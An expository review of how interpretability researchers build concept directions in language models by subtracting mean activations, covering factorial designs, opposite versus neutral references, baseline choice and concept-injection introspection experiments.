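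Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction*, argued that pure insertion does not hold for the brain, because mental processes interact. Their example was naming objects. Recognising an object activates part of the lower temporal lobe. Retrieving the sound of its name strongly changes that activation, but does not activate the region by itself. Price, Moore and Friston (1997), in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*, stated that the difference between two tasks therefore contains the added process plus its effect on the processes already running.

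Pure insertion sometimes holds. *Timing the Brain* describes a task in which people judged whether a digit was above or below five. Dehaene varied how the digit was written, how far it was from five and which hand gave the answer, and the effects on reaction time were additive. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory*, a study of a patient with damaged short-term memory, likewise concludes that the logic of subtraction works for remembering the sounds of words, though perhaps not for other abilities. Whether two processes interact should therefore be tested case by case.

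### Varying two things at once

The test that Friston and colleagues proposed is a factorial design, which varies two things independently and measures every combination. With two factors that have two levels each, there are four conditions. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern found in the naming experiment:

| Response of one region | Viewing (1) | Naming (2) |
|---|---|---|
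| Colours (A) | A1 = 10 | A2 = 10 |
| Objects (B) | B1 = 12 | B2 = 18 |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the other:

main effect of objects = ½[(B1 + B2) − (A1 + A2)] = ½(30 − 20) = 5

main effect of naming = ½[(A2 + B2) − (A1 + B1)] = ½(28 − 22) = 3.

The interaction is the amount by which one factor changes the effect of the other:

interaction = (B2 − A2) − (B1 − A1) = 8 − 2 = 6.

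Under pure insertion the interaction would be zero. Here, naming adds 6 for objects (B2 − B1 = 6) and nothing for colours (A2 − A1 = 0), so the whole difference is interaction. A researcher who had only the two object conditions would miss this and might conclude that the region retrieves names.

The same formulas work when each cell holds a mean activation vector. In the earlier example with concepts A and B, the effect of A was (1, 0) without B and (3, 2) with it. The cosine between these vectors is 0.83. The main effect of A is their average, (2, 1), which differs from its effect in either context. The interaction is (3, 2) − (1, 0) = (2, 2).

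A can still have a single direction when the interaction is non-zero. If the effect of A with B present were (3, 0) instead of (3, 2), the interaction would be (2, 0), which points the same way as A's effect. A would keep its direction, and B would only make the effect stronger. So a researcher needs to check the interaction's direction as well as its length. With real data the interaction will never be exactly zero, so she also has to compare it with the interactions that arise by chance when she shuffles the labels.

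Friston (1998), in *Imaging neuroscience*, considers a way to keep the additive account. There may be a further process that integrates the other two and runs only when both are present. In the vector example, this would be a third variable, "A and B together", with direction (2, 2). Every activation is then a sum again, as the mixture reading requires. But this repair always works, because any four means can be written as a constant, an effect of A, an effect of B and an interaction. With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 1,024 combinations and just as many terms. An interaction term therefore counts as a stored variable only if there is further evidence for it, for example that later layers respond to it. Without such evidence, the sum only restates the data, and the relational reading is the better description.

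Price and colleagues also recommend conjunction analysis, which uses several pairs of tasks and looks for the difference they all share. The baselines can be imperfect, as long as the process of interest is the only difference common to all the pairs. Averaging over contrast pairs is weaker. If a side property adds 8 units in one type of pair and nothing in three others, the average still contains 2 units of it, whereas a conjunction would leave it out.

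### When a relation is itself a variable

Friston's paper also gives a good example of the relational reading. Suppose that a visual area responds more to words than to strings of made-up letters. The area might respond to any string of letters, and respond more to words only because other areas, which retrieve the sounds of words, boost its activity. Shutting down those other areas might then remove the difference. The difference would be real, but it would be wrong to call the visual area a word-form area, because it would have no word detector of its own.

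One reply is that networks compute with differences too. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer trained on the moves of Othello, a game played with black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear classifiers on its activations. Classifiers that had to tell black discs from white were only 62% to 75% accurate, while those that had to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%. "Mine" is a relation between a disc and the player whose turn it is, but the network stores it along a direction like any other property.

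This case also shows that a poor choice of factors can produce an interaction. Let m be the direction from "yours" to "mine", and suppose for simplicity that the network stores nothing else about a disc. The mean for a black disc minus the mean for a white disc is m on Black's turns and −m on White's. If the turns are equally common, the main effect of colour is zero, and the interaction between colour and turn is 2m. Someone who compared black with white over whole games would then find no difference. Someone who used only Black's turns would recover m exactly and call it "black". Adding her vector would do what she expected on Black's turns and the opposite on White's. In the table of predictions, such a reversal is evidence for the relational reading, but here the network stores a single variable, which she has mislabelled.

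### Features relative to assumptions

The Othello researchers found the better description because they tried other categories. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, location in the model, dataset and definition of the feature. Even the word "gender" can cover different things. Park and colleagues define concepts through counterfactual word pairs and studied the change from "king" to "queen", while Templeton and colleagues studied gender bias in sentences about nurses.

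Joshi and colleagues make a more general argument about identifiability. The available evidence identifies a quantity if every explanation that fits the evidence gives it the same value. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, if every positive review in a collection is of a comedy and every negative one is of a war film, the reviews cannot show whether the network represents sentiment separately from genre. Joshi and colleagues mention the sparse shift autoencoder, a method that provably recovers the concepts that change between paired texts, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them.

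More data of the same sort would not help, because many sets of variables can describe the same activations. Suppose a model rewrites each activation as two numbers, u and v. Another model could use u + v and u − v and reconstruct the activation equally well, because u and v can be recovered from them. If u stands for speech and v for music, both of the second model's variables mix the two. To prefer one set, researchers have to assume something about how the data arise, such as that the underlying causes vary independently. Joshi and colleagues, following Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), treat such an assumption as specifying which features are interesting, rather than as a claim about what ultimately exists.

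They connect this with structuralism in the philosophy of science, the view that knowledge concerns relations and invariants rather than things in themselves. This partly supports the relational reading. On the structuralist view, no single list of variables is privileged, but some structure can still persist across datasets and interventions, which is much of what a defender of the feature reading wants. How much a researcher can recover also depends on what she varies. The original two averages cannot separate sentiment from genre because they give only one difference. To separate the two effects, she can add glowing reviews of war films and scathing reviews of comedies, and compute all four means.

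## Comparing a concept with its opposite or with its absence

Crossing sentiment with genre separates the two, but the researcher must still choose what to subtract from the glowing reviews. Subtracting scathing reviews gives a bipolar contrast, between praise and blame, while subtracting texts without opinion gives a unipolar contrast, between praise and its absence. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues illustrate the choice with "This film is wonderful", which one can compare with either "This film is awful" or "This film lasts two hours". Either subtraction could be called "the sentiment direction", but the two vectors can point in very different directions.

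### Concepts as pairs of words

An influential definition of a concept direction covers only the bipolar case. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define a concept through counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", which differ only in that concept. They work at the last step of the model, where it turns its final activation into a probability for each token. Write λ(x) for the final activation on text x, and γ(y) for the vector that the model stores for output token y, called its unembedding. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so

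log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · [γ(queen) − γ(king)].

The odds between the two words depend only on the difference between their unembeddings. If the differences for king and queen, man and woman, and actor and actress all point the same way, gender has one direction in the output space. The dot product of λ(x) with that direction measures which gender the next word is likely to have. Gender also has a direction in the space of final activations, and adding it to λ(x) should raise the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the word is English or French.

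These two directions can differ. If the difference between unembeddings is (2, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language, adding (1, 0) to the final activation raises the log odds for gender by 2 but also raises those for language by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log odds for gender by 2 and leaves those for language unchanged. Park and colleagues connect the two directions by changing the inner product, the rule for computing lengths and angles. Under their causal inner product, concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Park and colleagues estimate this inner product as γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. The steering direction is then Cov(γ)⁻¹ times the difference between unembeddings. Linear discriminant analysis also multiplies a difference of means by an inverse covariance matrix, but it uses the covariance within the two sets.

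Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2 with pairs from a dataset of word analogies. The differences within counterfactual pairs were more parallel to the concept's direction than those within random pairs. According to the survey by Lee and colleagues, this pattern held for gender, plurals, translation, and countries and their capitals, but not for parts and wholes. Lee and colleagues also note that the theory covers only the last layer. The theory therefore gives no guarantee for the middle layers, where researchers often compute difference-of-means directions.

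### Features without an opposite

The word "king" can be paired with "queen", but no word differs from "dog" only in not being an animal. "Oak", "stone" and "Tuesday" are all non-animals, and subtracting each of them from "dog" gives a different vector. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to features like "animal" that have no opposite. In a 2024 talk on the same work, Park and colleagues said that a linear direction can encode only a binary concept. Lee and colleagues give the Golden Gate Bridge as another example. It has no opposite, but researchers found a direction for it in the model Claude 3 Sonnet.

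In the 2025 theory, a feature such as "is an animal" has its own vector, with a length as well as a direction. A contrast between two values, such as bird and reptile, is the difference between their vectors. If a category has the four values mammal, bird, reptile and fish, their vectors can form the corners of a tetrahedron (a kind of polytope), whose six edges are the contrasts between pairs of values. The edges determine the tetrahedron's shape and size but not its position, because shifting the whole tetrahedron changes all four feature vectors without changing any of the contrasts.

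Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, in Gemma and LLaMA-3. They also proved a relationship between the hierarchy of concepts and the geometry of their vectors. For example, the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" should be orthogonal to the vector for "animal". This part of the work has been criticized the most. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality and polytopes occur practically everywhere, including where the theory says they should not. Lee and colleagues explain why this can happen. Unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal too. This concern also applies to the causal inner product, because it is equivalent to whitening the unembeddings and then taking ordinary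 dot products.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds the hierarchical geometry real and robust but derives it from how often words appear near one another, without exactly orthogonal concept directions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the 2025 method handles only concepts that fit in a single token, so it can't handle the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The distinction between a feature and a contrast depends only on subtraction, so none of these objections affects it.

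### Why a difference needs no origin

A vector for the presence of a feature needs an origin, a point that counts as having none of it. The model's output doesn't determine this origin, because adding the same vector t to every unembedding γ(y) leaves every probability unchanged. Each token's score λ(x) · γ(y) changes by λ(x) · t, which is the same for all tokens. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom, together with the freedom to apply an invertible linear map, to put activations and unembeddings into one shared space.

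Suppose animal words project to 5 on some direction and all other words to 2. A shift of 10 would change these values to 15 and 12. The gap is 3 in both cases, and a contrast uses only the gap. We can say that "dog" has three units of "is an animal" and "stone" has none only if we first choose to count 2, or 12 after the shift, as zero.

The problem is the same for activations inside the network. The mean activation on glowing reviews is a poor vector for praise, because it includes everything that all texts have in common. In a unipolar contrast, the researcher takes the neutral mean as the origin. In a bipolar contrast she needs no origin, but she also learns nothing about where neutral texts lie. They could be halfway between praise and blame, close to blame, or off to one side. (The mean over many unrelated texts is another possible origin.)

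Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, turn this into a general test. They ask which claims about a vector remain true when one redescribes every activation h as Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed shift. (A group action is, roughly, a consistent system of such changes.) The difference between two activations becomes

(Ah₁ + t) − (Ah₂ + t) = A(h₁ − h₂).

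The shift cancels in a difference, so two pairs that had the same difference before the change still have the same difference after it. In the additive model, the constant b becomes Ab + t, so the origin moves with the description. Each feature direction f becomes Af, while the features' strengths stay the same. The weights w of a linear classifier are instead multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. Yao and colleagues conclude that a classifier's weights and a difference of means are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length.

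So subtracting means requires no notion of length or angle, but researchers usually also report cosines and lengths. Shifts and rotations preserve both the lengths of differences and the cosines between them. Uniform rescaling preserves only the cosines, and an arbitrary A can change both. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but if A adds half the second coordinate to the first, they become (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), whose cosine is 0.45.

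Whether this matters depends on where in the network the researcher takes the vectors. Standard dot-product attention compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others. A matching change to the keys can undo any invertible change to the queries, so the angles among the keys can change while the network still computes the same function. Yao and colleagues therefore say that these angles are not properties of the function. This particular change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it is not a reason against measuring angles there.

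Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular trained network are facts about that network, but anyone who wants to draw a more general conclusion must show that the angles recur across training runs. They use the example of the causal inner product to answer the possible objection that their proposal only renames assumptions researchers already make. Once researchers have named their inner product, a dispute about whether concepts are orthogonal becomes a question about which inner product makes them orthogonal.

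### Two features or one axis

Suppose that a researcher has three sets of reviews: praise, blame and neutral. Call their mean activations μ₊, μ₋ and μ₀. Subtracting and adding μ₀ changes nothing, so

μ₊ − μ₋ = (μ₊ − μ₀) − (μ₋ − μ₀).

The bipolar vector is the praise-minus-neutral vector minus the blame-minus-neutral vector. This holds for any neutral set, even a badly chosen one, because the same neutral mean is subtracted in both unipolar vectors and cancels. The two unipolar vectors determine the bipolar one, but they can't be recovered from it, because many pairs of unipolar vectors have the same difference.

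It is tempting to use the unipolar vectors to find out whether the network stores praise and blame as two features or as one scale. If there were only one scale, with neutral texts in the middle, the two vectors would point in opposite directions. If they are at right angles, two separate features seem more likely. But a network could also have a single valence axis v, running from blame to praise, and a further "evaluative" feature e, which is present whenever a text gives an opinion of either kind. The two cases give these differences:

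| Difference of means | Separate features p and n | Valence axis v and shared feature e |
|---|---|---|
| Praise minus neutral | p | v + e |
| Blame minus neutral | n | −v + e |
| Praise minus blame | p − n | 2v |

The dot product of the two unipolar vectors in the last column is

(v + e) · (−v + e) = |e|² − |v|²,

which is zero whenever v and e are equally long. Take p = (1, 0) and n = (0, 1) in the first case, and v = (0.5, −0.5) and e = (0.5, 0.5) in the second. Then v + e = (1, 0) and −v + e = (0, 1), so all the means are identical in the two cases.

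You can't tell from the means alone whether there are two features or one axis, whatever the angle between the unipolar vectors. Any two vectors p and n can be rewritten as v + e and −v + e, with v = ½(p − n) and e = ½(p + n). When v and e are orthogonal, the cosine between the unipolar vectors depends only on the relative lengths of v and e. It is −0.6 if e is half as long as v, and 0.6 if e is twice as long. So a network with a single valence axis could give praise and blame vectors that point in roughly the same direction, if the neutral texts differ from both in some larger way.

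Sampling error can have the same effect as e. Both unipolar vectors use the same estimate of μ₀, so an error of ε in that estimate shifts both by −ε. Suppose that praise and blame are exact opposites around neutral, with differences v and −v. The researcher then measures v − ε and −v − ε. If ε is as long as v, the measured vectors are at right angles, and she might conclude that she has found two features. She can avoid this by using a different half of the neutral texts for each vector, which makes the two errors independent and the dot product correct on average. Green, Goldman and Salovey (1993) raised a similar concern about human moods in *Measurement error masks bipolarity in affect ratings*.

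To choose between the two accounts, she needs to know how individual texts vary. She could use a mildly positive review, with praise at a fifth of its usual strength. With separate features, its activation lies at (0.2, 0) relative to neutral. On the valence account, if e is either fully present or absent, it lies at e + 0.2v = (0.6, 0.4). She could also use a review that praises the acting and condemns the script. With separate features, its activation lies at (1, 1), whereas on the valence account the two opinions cancel along v, which leaves (0.5, 0.5).

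These tests rule out only the version in which e is a simple switch. Suppose instead that e measures the total amount of opinion. If a text has praise of strength s and blame of strength r, then

s·p + r·n = (s + r)·e + (s − r)·v.

The two accounts now give the same activation for every possible text, so evidence to distinguish them has to come from how the network writes and uses these quantities. If disabling one group of attention heads removes p but not n from the activations, and disabling another group does the reverse, that supports separate features. If one group writes v for both kinds of review and another writes e, that supports the valence axis. Later layers responding to blame alone would be weaker evidence for separate features, because a layer can compute the strength of blame from e and v as easily as it can read it from n.

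A dataset without neutral texts cannot show whether a network represents a concept's opposite or only its absence. *TOPol* (Gomez, Taibi and Kooistra, 2025) searched the activations of Gemma 3 4B on 9,986 Amazon reviews for reproducible ways to split each topic's reviews into two groups, without using the star ratings. In each of 14 topics, the search found an axis that matched the difference between the high-rated and low-rated means, with cosines of 0.71 to 0.97. But the dataset left out three-star reviews, and splitting a set in two always produces two poles. The search also found 106 equally reproducible axes that were nearly at right angles to sentiment. One of them separated reviews of computer peripherals from reviews of audio equipment, which are not opposites. A reproducible axis with two ends is therefore not evidence that the network treats the ends as opposite values of one concept.

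### Changing the reference in five models

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference matters by changing it while keeping the topic the same. They wrote short sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts: sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression. For films, they compared the positive sentence "I found the film wonderfully engaging" with a negative sentence, with a plain description ("I watched the film in the evening") and with a statement of indifference ("I had no strong feelings about the film"). For politics, they compared left-wing positions with right-wing ones, descriptions of the debate and undecided speakers. For depression, they compared symptoms with flourishing, ordinary functioning and an explicit denial of the symptom.

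They ran the sentences through five models and averaged the activations over all tokens at a middle layer. For each reference, they computed the difference-of-means direction from some of the topics. They then measured how much of the difference for the left-out topics lay along that direction, as a share of its squared length. This share is the squared cosine between the two, so 25% corresponds to a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5. The averages, in per cent, were:

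| Comparison | Gemma 2 (2B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive – negative | 40.8 | 35.1 | 22.3 | 24.4 | 19.0 |
| Positive – description | 37.3 | 42.0 | 65.9 | 52.6 | 11.1 |
| Positive – indifference | 75.6 | 79.6 | 92.9 | 87.7 | 17.0 |
| Left – right | 6.4 | 8.5 | 33.0 | 14.4 | 2.2 |
| Left – description | 65.1 | 57.3 | 58.6 | 62.3 | 59.5 |
| Left – undecided | 63.8 | 56.7 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 58.8 |
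| Symptom – flourishing | 22.0 | 20.2 | 33.9 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| Symptom – ordinary functioning | 30.4 | 32.7 | 46.2 | 34.6 | 16.3 |
| Symptom – explicit denial | 68.0 | 68.6 | 88.7 | 80.3 | 29.2 |

In 12 of the 15 combinations of model and concept, comparing the concept with its opposite gave the lowest share. Many of the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for symptoms against flourishing in Llama, for example, runs from 7.7% to 54.6%.

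These figures do not show that the unipolar vectors are better directions for the concept. Each figure compares a direction with new differences of the same kind, so it measures how well a contrast repeats across topics, and repeated wording raises it as much as repeated meaning does. In the hobbies example, the symptom is that hobbies "have lost all their appeal" and the denial is that they "have not lost their ordinary appeal". If the other topics follow the same pattern, much of the difference in each topic is the word "not". Left-wing and right-wing positions, by contrast, differ in their policies, which change with the topic.

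Suppose, for example, that the difference for each topic has a concept part of length 1 and, at right angles to it, a topic-specific part of length 1.5. Averaging over many topics leaves only the concept part, so the averaged direction accounts for 1/(1 + 2.25), or 31%, of the squared length of a new topic's difference. If a difference in sentence frame adds the same part of length 2 to every topic, at right angles to the others, the averaged direction accounts for 5/7.25, or 69%, but its cosine with the concept falls from 1 to 0.45.

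The choice of reference also affected how much a single direction missed. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted a conceptor, a filter with several directions, to the same sentences and kept its ten leading directions. It preserved more of the new differences than the single direction did in 44 of the 45 comparisons. For depression in Llama, its advantage was 43.9 percentage points with flourishing as the reference and 3.7 points with explicit denial. In OLMo, the advantage was 2.6 points with flourishing and 3.6 with explicit denial.

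The exception was OLMo's comparison of positive with negative sentiment, where the single direction preserved 19.0% and the ten-direction filter only 3.7%, although the 95% interval for the gap just includes zero. The filter had selected the directions along which the sentences varied most, and these mostly missed the contrast between positive and negative. Shrinkage does not explain the gap, because the filter barely shrank the directions it kept. Keeping twenty directions raised the filter's figure to 22.2%. When Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used the activation at the last token instead of averaging over tokens, the filter preserved more than the single direction. Using more directions is therefore not always better, and the result depends on how one reads the activations.

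### What each vector moves

In the same study, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared bipolar and unipolar vectors by steering with them. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two opposite poles apart. They then added each vector to the activations, scaled to the same length, and recorded the change in the classifier's standardised score for the positive pole. The bipolar vectors raised this score by 0.294 on average and the unipolar ones by 0.055.

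The contrast is sharpest for political stance in OLMo. The left-minus-right direction preserved only 2.2% of a new topic's difference, while the two directions with a neutral reference preserved about 59%. But adding the left-minus-right direction raised the score for left-wing positions by about 0.53, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the other two. In Qwen, adding a left-minus-neutral vector moved the score slightly towards the right. The part of the neutral-reference vectors that repeats across topics may reflect taking a position, or how the sentences are worded, more than being left-wing.

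This comparison favours the bipolar vectors, because the classifier learned to separate the same two poles, using the same topics. Because the classifier is linear, adding a fixed vector changes its score by the same amount on every input, so testing on held-out sentences gives no further evidence about the vector's effect. The result still shows that a vector from a unipolar contrast can consist largely of something other than the difference between the poles.

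One of the study's controls lets us estimate how much. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues averaged the means of the two poles and subtracted the neutral mean, which gives e = ½(p + n). Adding this vector, again at the same length, changed the score by only −0.010. If v and e are orthogonal, the three average effects fit an e four to five times as long as v, and the two unipolar vectors would then have a cosine of about 0.9. This estimate is rough because it combines averages over different models and concepts, and because e includes sampling error and any wording that the neutral sentences share. It also doesn't show whether the two poles are one axis or two features, since two features with similar directions would give the same numbers.

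The choice of contrast matters even more when the goal is to strengthen whichever opinion a text already expresses. Adding a fixed vector cannot do this, because a vector that strengthens praise weakens blame. One can instead stretch each activation away from a midpoint along the line between two means. Stretching along the line between the two poles strengthened both poles on average in all 30 combinations of model, concept and neutral reference. Stretching along the line between the positive pole and a neutral reference strengthened both in only 4, and on average it weakened the opposite pole. In 60 separate tests on left-out topics, however, stretching along the line between the two poles strengthened both in 38, while a bipolar conceptor with twenty directions did so in 56.

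These results all concern a classifier's scores. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also had the models write text, but only with steering based on the two opposite poles. Another language model judged whether each steered response expressed the intended pole more strongly than the unsteered one. With ties counted as failures, adding the difference of means succeeded in 13.4% of judgments and applying the full conceptor filter succeeded in 47.1%. Simply asking the model to express the pole more strongly succeeded in 74.4%.

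## Comparing one concept with the average of many others

Praise can be compared with blame or with a neutral review, but bread has no opposite, and it is hard to say what a text about bread would look like without the bread. Researchers who need vectors for many such concepts often subtract the mean activation over a baseline set of unrelated inputs from each concept's activation. They use the same baseline for every concept, so the choice of baseline words affects all the vectors.

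### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Several recent studies use such vectors to test whether a language model can report on its own internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation for "Tell me about bread" at the last token before the model's answer and subtracted the mean activation for the same prompt with other random words. Lindsey then steered the model with this vector while it answered the question about injected thoughts.

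A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability functional, stresses that it is highly unreliable, and makes no claim about subjective experience.

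*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies the recipe to 500 words in Gemma 3 27B, a model with public weights, using 100 common nouns as the baseline. When the vector was added at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of 4, the model reported an injected thought in 38% of trials on average. It never did so without an injection. The rate was at least 90% for 55 of the words, including "garlic", and zero for 63, including "silk".

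Other studies use variants of this method. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, subtract the mean over English words in the model's vocabulary. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, use 50 baseline words and average over all the tokens of the prompt. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the prompt "Here is a word: bread", takes the activation at the word itself and subtracts the mean over 99 baseline words. All three rescale each vector to length 1 before multiplying it by a strength.

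### What the baseline does to each vector

Write h(c) for the activation on concept c and b for the mean activation over the baseline set. The concept vector is

v(c) = h(c) − b.

This is a difference of means with only one input in the positive set. The subtraction again removes whatever is the same for every word, such as the chat format. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline because the shared part would otherwise dominate the cosines between concepts.

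Subtracting the baseline average leaves every property in which "bread" differs from the average baseline word. These may include being a food, being a physical object and being a short, common word. With only one positive input, the incidental properties don't average out. The vector also contains negative amounts of properties that are common in the baseline but that "bread" lacks. If 40% of the baseline words are abstract, and the abstractness feature has strength 1 on those words and 0 on "bread" and the other baseline words, the vector for "bread" includes −0.4 times the abstractness direction.

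Now replace the baseline with another whose mean is b′. The new vector is

v′(c) = h(c) − b′ = v(c) + (b − b′).

The shift b − b′ does not depend on c, so all the concept vectors move by the same amount. The difference between any two of them stays the same, because the baseline cancels, as the neutral mean did between praise and blame:

v(c₁) − v(c₂) = h(c₁) − h(c₂).

But each vector's own direction changes, unless the shift happens to be parallel to it.

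Suppose that the first coordinate of an activation measures how concrete a word is and the second how closely it relates to food. "Bread" is at (4, 3) and "trumpet" at (4, 0). A baseline of concrete and abstract words has its mean at (2, 0.5), and a baseline of concrete words only has its mean at (4, 1):

| | Mixed baseline | Concrete baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "bread" | (2, 2.5) | (0, 2) |
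| Vector for "trumpet" | (2, −0.5) | (0, −1) |
| "Bread" minus "trumpet" | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.42 | −1 |

The vector for "trumpet" mostly encodes "physical object" with the mixed baseline and only "not food" with the concrete baseline. Both are correct descriptions of how a trumpet differs from the baseline words, but neither includes music, because this small space has no coordinate for it.

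Once the vectors are rescaled to length 1, the differences between them depend on the baseline. With the mixed baseline, the rescaled vectors are (0.62, 0.78) and (0.97, −0.24), which differ by (−0.35, 1.02). With the concrete baseline, they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which differ by (0, 2). To get differences that do not depend on the baseline, a researcher has to subtract before rescaling.

Rescaling also changes how much of the concept is injected at a given strength. If the baseline is far from the concepts, all their vectors share a long offset, which leaves less of each rescaled vector for the concept itself.

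### New words of the same kind, or of another kind

How far the vectors move depends on how the two baselines differ. Suppose first that a researcher draws two baselines of n words each, independently and at random, from the same population of words. Let T be the total variance of the activations in that population, meaning the average squared distance between one word's activation and the population mean. The mean of n independent words has an expected squared distance of T/n from the population mean. The errors of the two baselines are independent, so their expected squares add up:

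expected squared shift = T/n + T/n = 2T/n.

With T = 400 and n = 100, the expected squared shift is 8, or a length of about 2.8, while a typical concept vector from this population has a length of about 20. The cosine between the vector's old and new versions is roughly n/(n + 1), or 0.99. It is about 0.98 with 50 baseline words but only about 0.5 with one. So averaging over a hundred words solves one problem, since it hardly matters which words were drawn.

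If the baselines come from populations with different means μ and μ′ and total variances T and T′, the expected squared shift is

‖μ − μ′‖² + T/n + T′/n.

The first term, the squared distance between the population means, does not shrink as n grows. If the population means are 15 apart and both total variances are 400, the expected squared shift is 233 with 100 words in each baseline and just over 225 with 10,000. Common nouns and all the English words in a model's vocabulary are different populations, so two studies that otherwise follow the same recipe may use systematically different vectors for the same concept if one averages over common nouns and the other over the whole English vocabulary.

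### Reading the cosines between 500 vectors

The concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* have 5,376 entries and a mean length of 4,664. The cosine between two of them is 0.032 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.281. That spread is about twenty times larger than the 0.014 expected for cosines between random directions in a space of that size. Many pairs of vectors are therefore clearly similar, and many others point in partly opposite directions, so the near-zero average does not mean that the network stores the concepts at right angles to one another. The average squared cosine, about 0.08, is what one would expect from random directions in a space of only 12 or 13 dimensions.

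The average cosine is close to zero mainly because the baseline mean is close to the mean of the concepts. The average is roughly m²/(1 + m²), where m is the distance between those two means divided by the typical distance of a concept from the concept mean. The reported average of 0.032 gives an m of about 0.18. If the baseline mean were as far from the concept mean as a typical concept is, m would be 1 and the average cosine would be about 0.5, with no change in the network. Sampling error in a baseline of 100 words accounts for about 0.01 of the reported average. The rest may be there because the baseline nouns differ slightly in kind from the 500 concepts.

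Comparing cosines between concepts is safer than interpreting a single cosine. Wybitul and colleagues compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" in Gemma 3 4B with the model's activations on pictures. In some middle layers, both vectors were more similar to white noise than to pictures of either fruit, possibly because the vectors shared an offset. In the early and late layers, each vector was more similar to pictures of its own fruit than to pictures of the other. If a(x) is the activation on a picture, then a(x) · v(apple) − a(x) · v(orange) is the same for every baseline. Wybitul and colleagues used cosines, which also depend on the vectors' lengths, so the difference between their cosines is only approximately independent of the baseline.

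### Would another baseline give the same reports?

The introspection studies inject a whole concept vector rather than the difference between two, so their results could depend on the baseline. For example, a model that reports "bread" when a researcher injects "bread" minus the average of 100 nouns might not do so if the baseline were 100 verbs or 100 foods. No published experiment appears to have varied the baseline while keeping the model, the concepts and the prompt the same.

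There is some reason to expect an effect on detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divides the 500 concepts into 242 that the model detected fairly often and 258 that it detected rarely or never, then takes the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. The baseline cancels in this difference. Replacing the often-detected concepts' components along this direction with those of random concepts from the other group cut their detection rate from 66% to 39%. The reverse swap raised the rate for the rarely detected concepts from 9% to 34%. Swapping everything except this component had effects of similar size, so the direction matters but doesn't fully explain detection.

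Changing the baseline adds the same vector to every concept vector. If that vector has a component along the detection direction, the change should make all the concepts easier to detect or all of them harder. Along this direction, prompts about concrete objects lie far toward the often-detected concepts, and prompts about abstract ideas lie far the other way. Subtracting a baseline of concrete nouns should therefore reduce detection in Gemma, and subtracting abstract nouns should increase it. The effect could be large, since the gap between the two kinds of prompt is about 5,400, more than the mean length of a concept vector. This prediction is based on measurements from other prompts, and nobody seems to have tested it.

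The usual control, a random direction of the same length, cannot separate the effect of a concept from the effect of whatever the concept vectors have in common, because a random direction lacks both. Zou and colleagues injected a concept vector at one of ten token positions and asked the model to identify the position or say that there had been no injection. Three models chose the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average. With random directions, accuracy fell to between 0% and 7%, so the length of the vector cannot explain the result, but what the concept vectors have in common still might. These vectors may have had more in common than most, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 words with the highest accuracy in earlier trials. Injecting the average of those 300 vectors would show how much the common part can do without any particular concept.

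Reversing the vector gives −v(c) = b − h(c), the average word minus "bread". Lindsey points out that this has no obvious meaning, unlike the reverse of praise minus blame. When reversed vectors were injected at a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 still reported an injected thought about as often as with the original vectors, but the words it named followed no clear pattern. A vector therefore does not have to represent a nameable concept to be detected, and a report of *some* thought is weaker evidence about the vector's content than a correct name.

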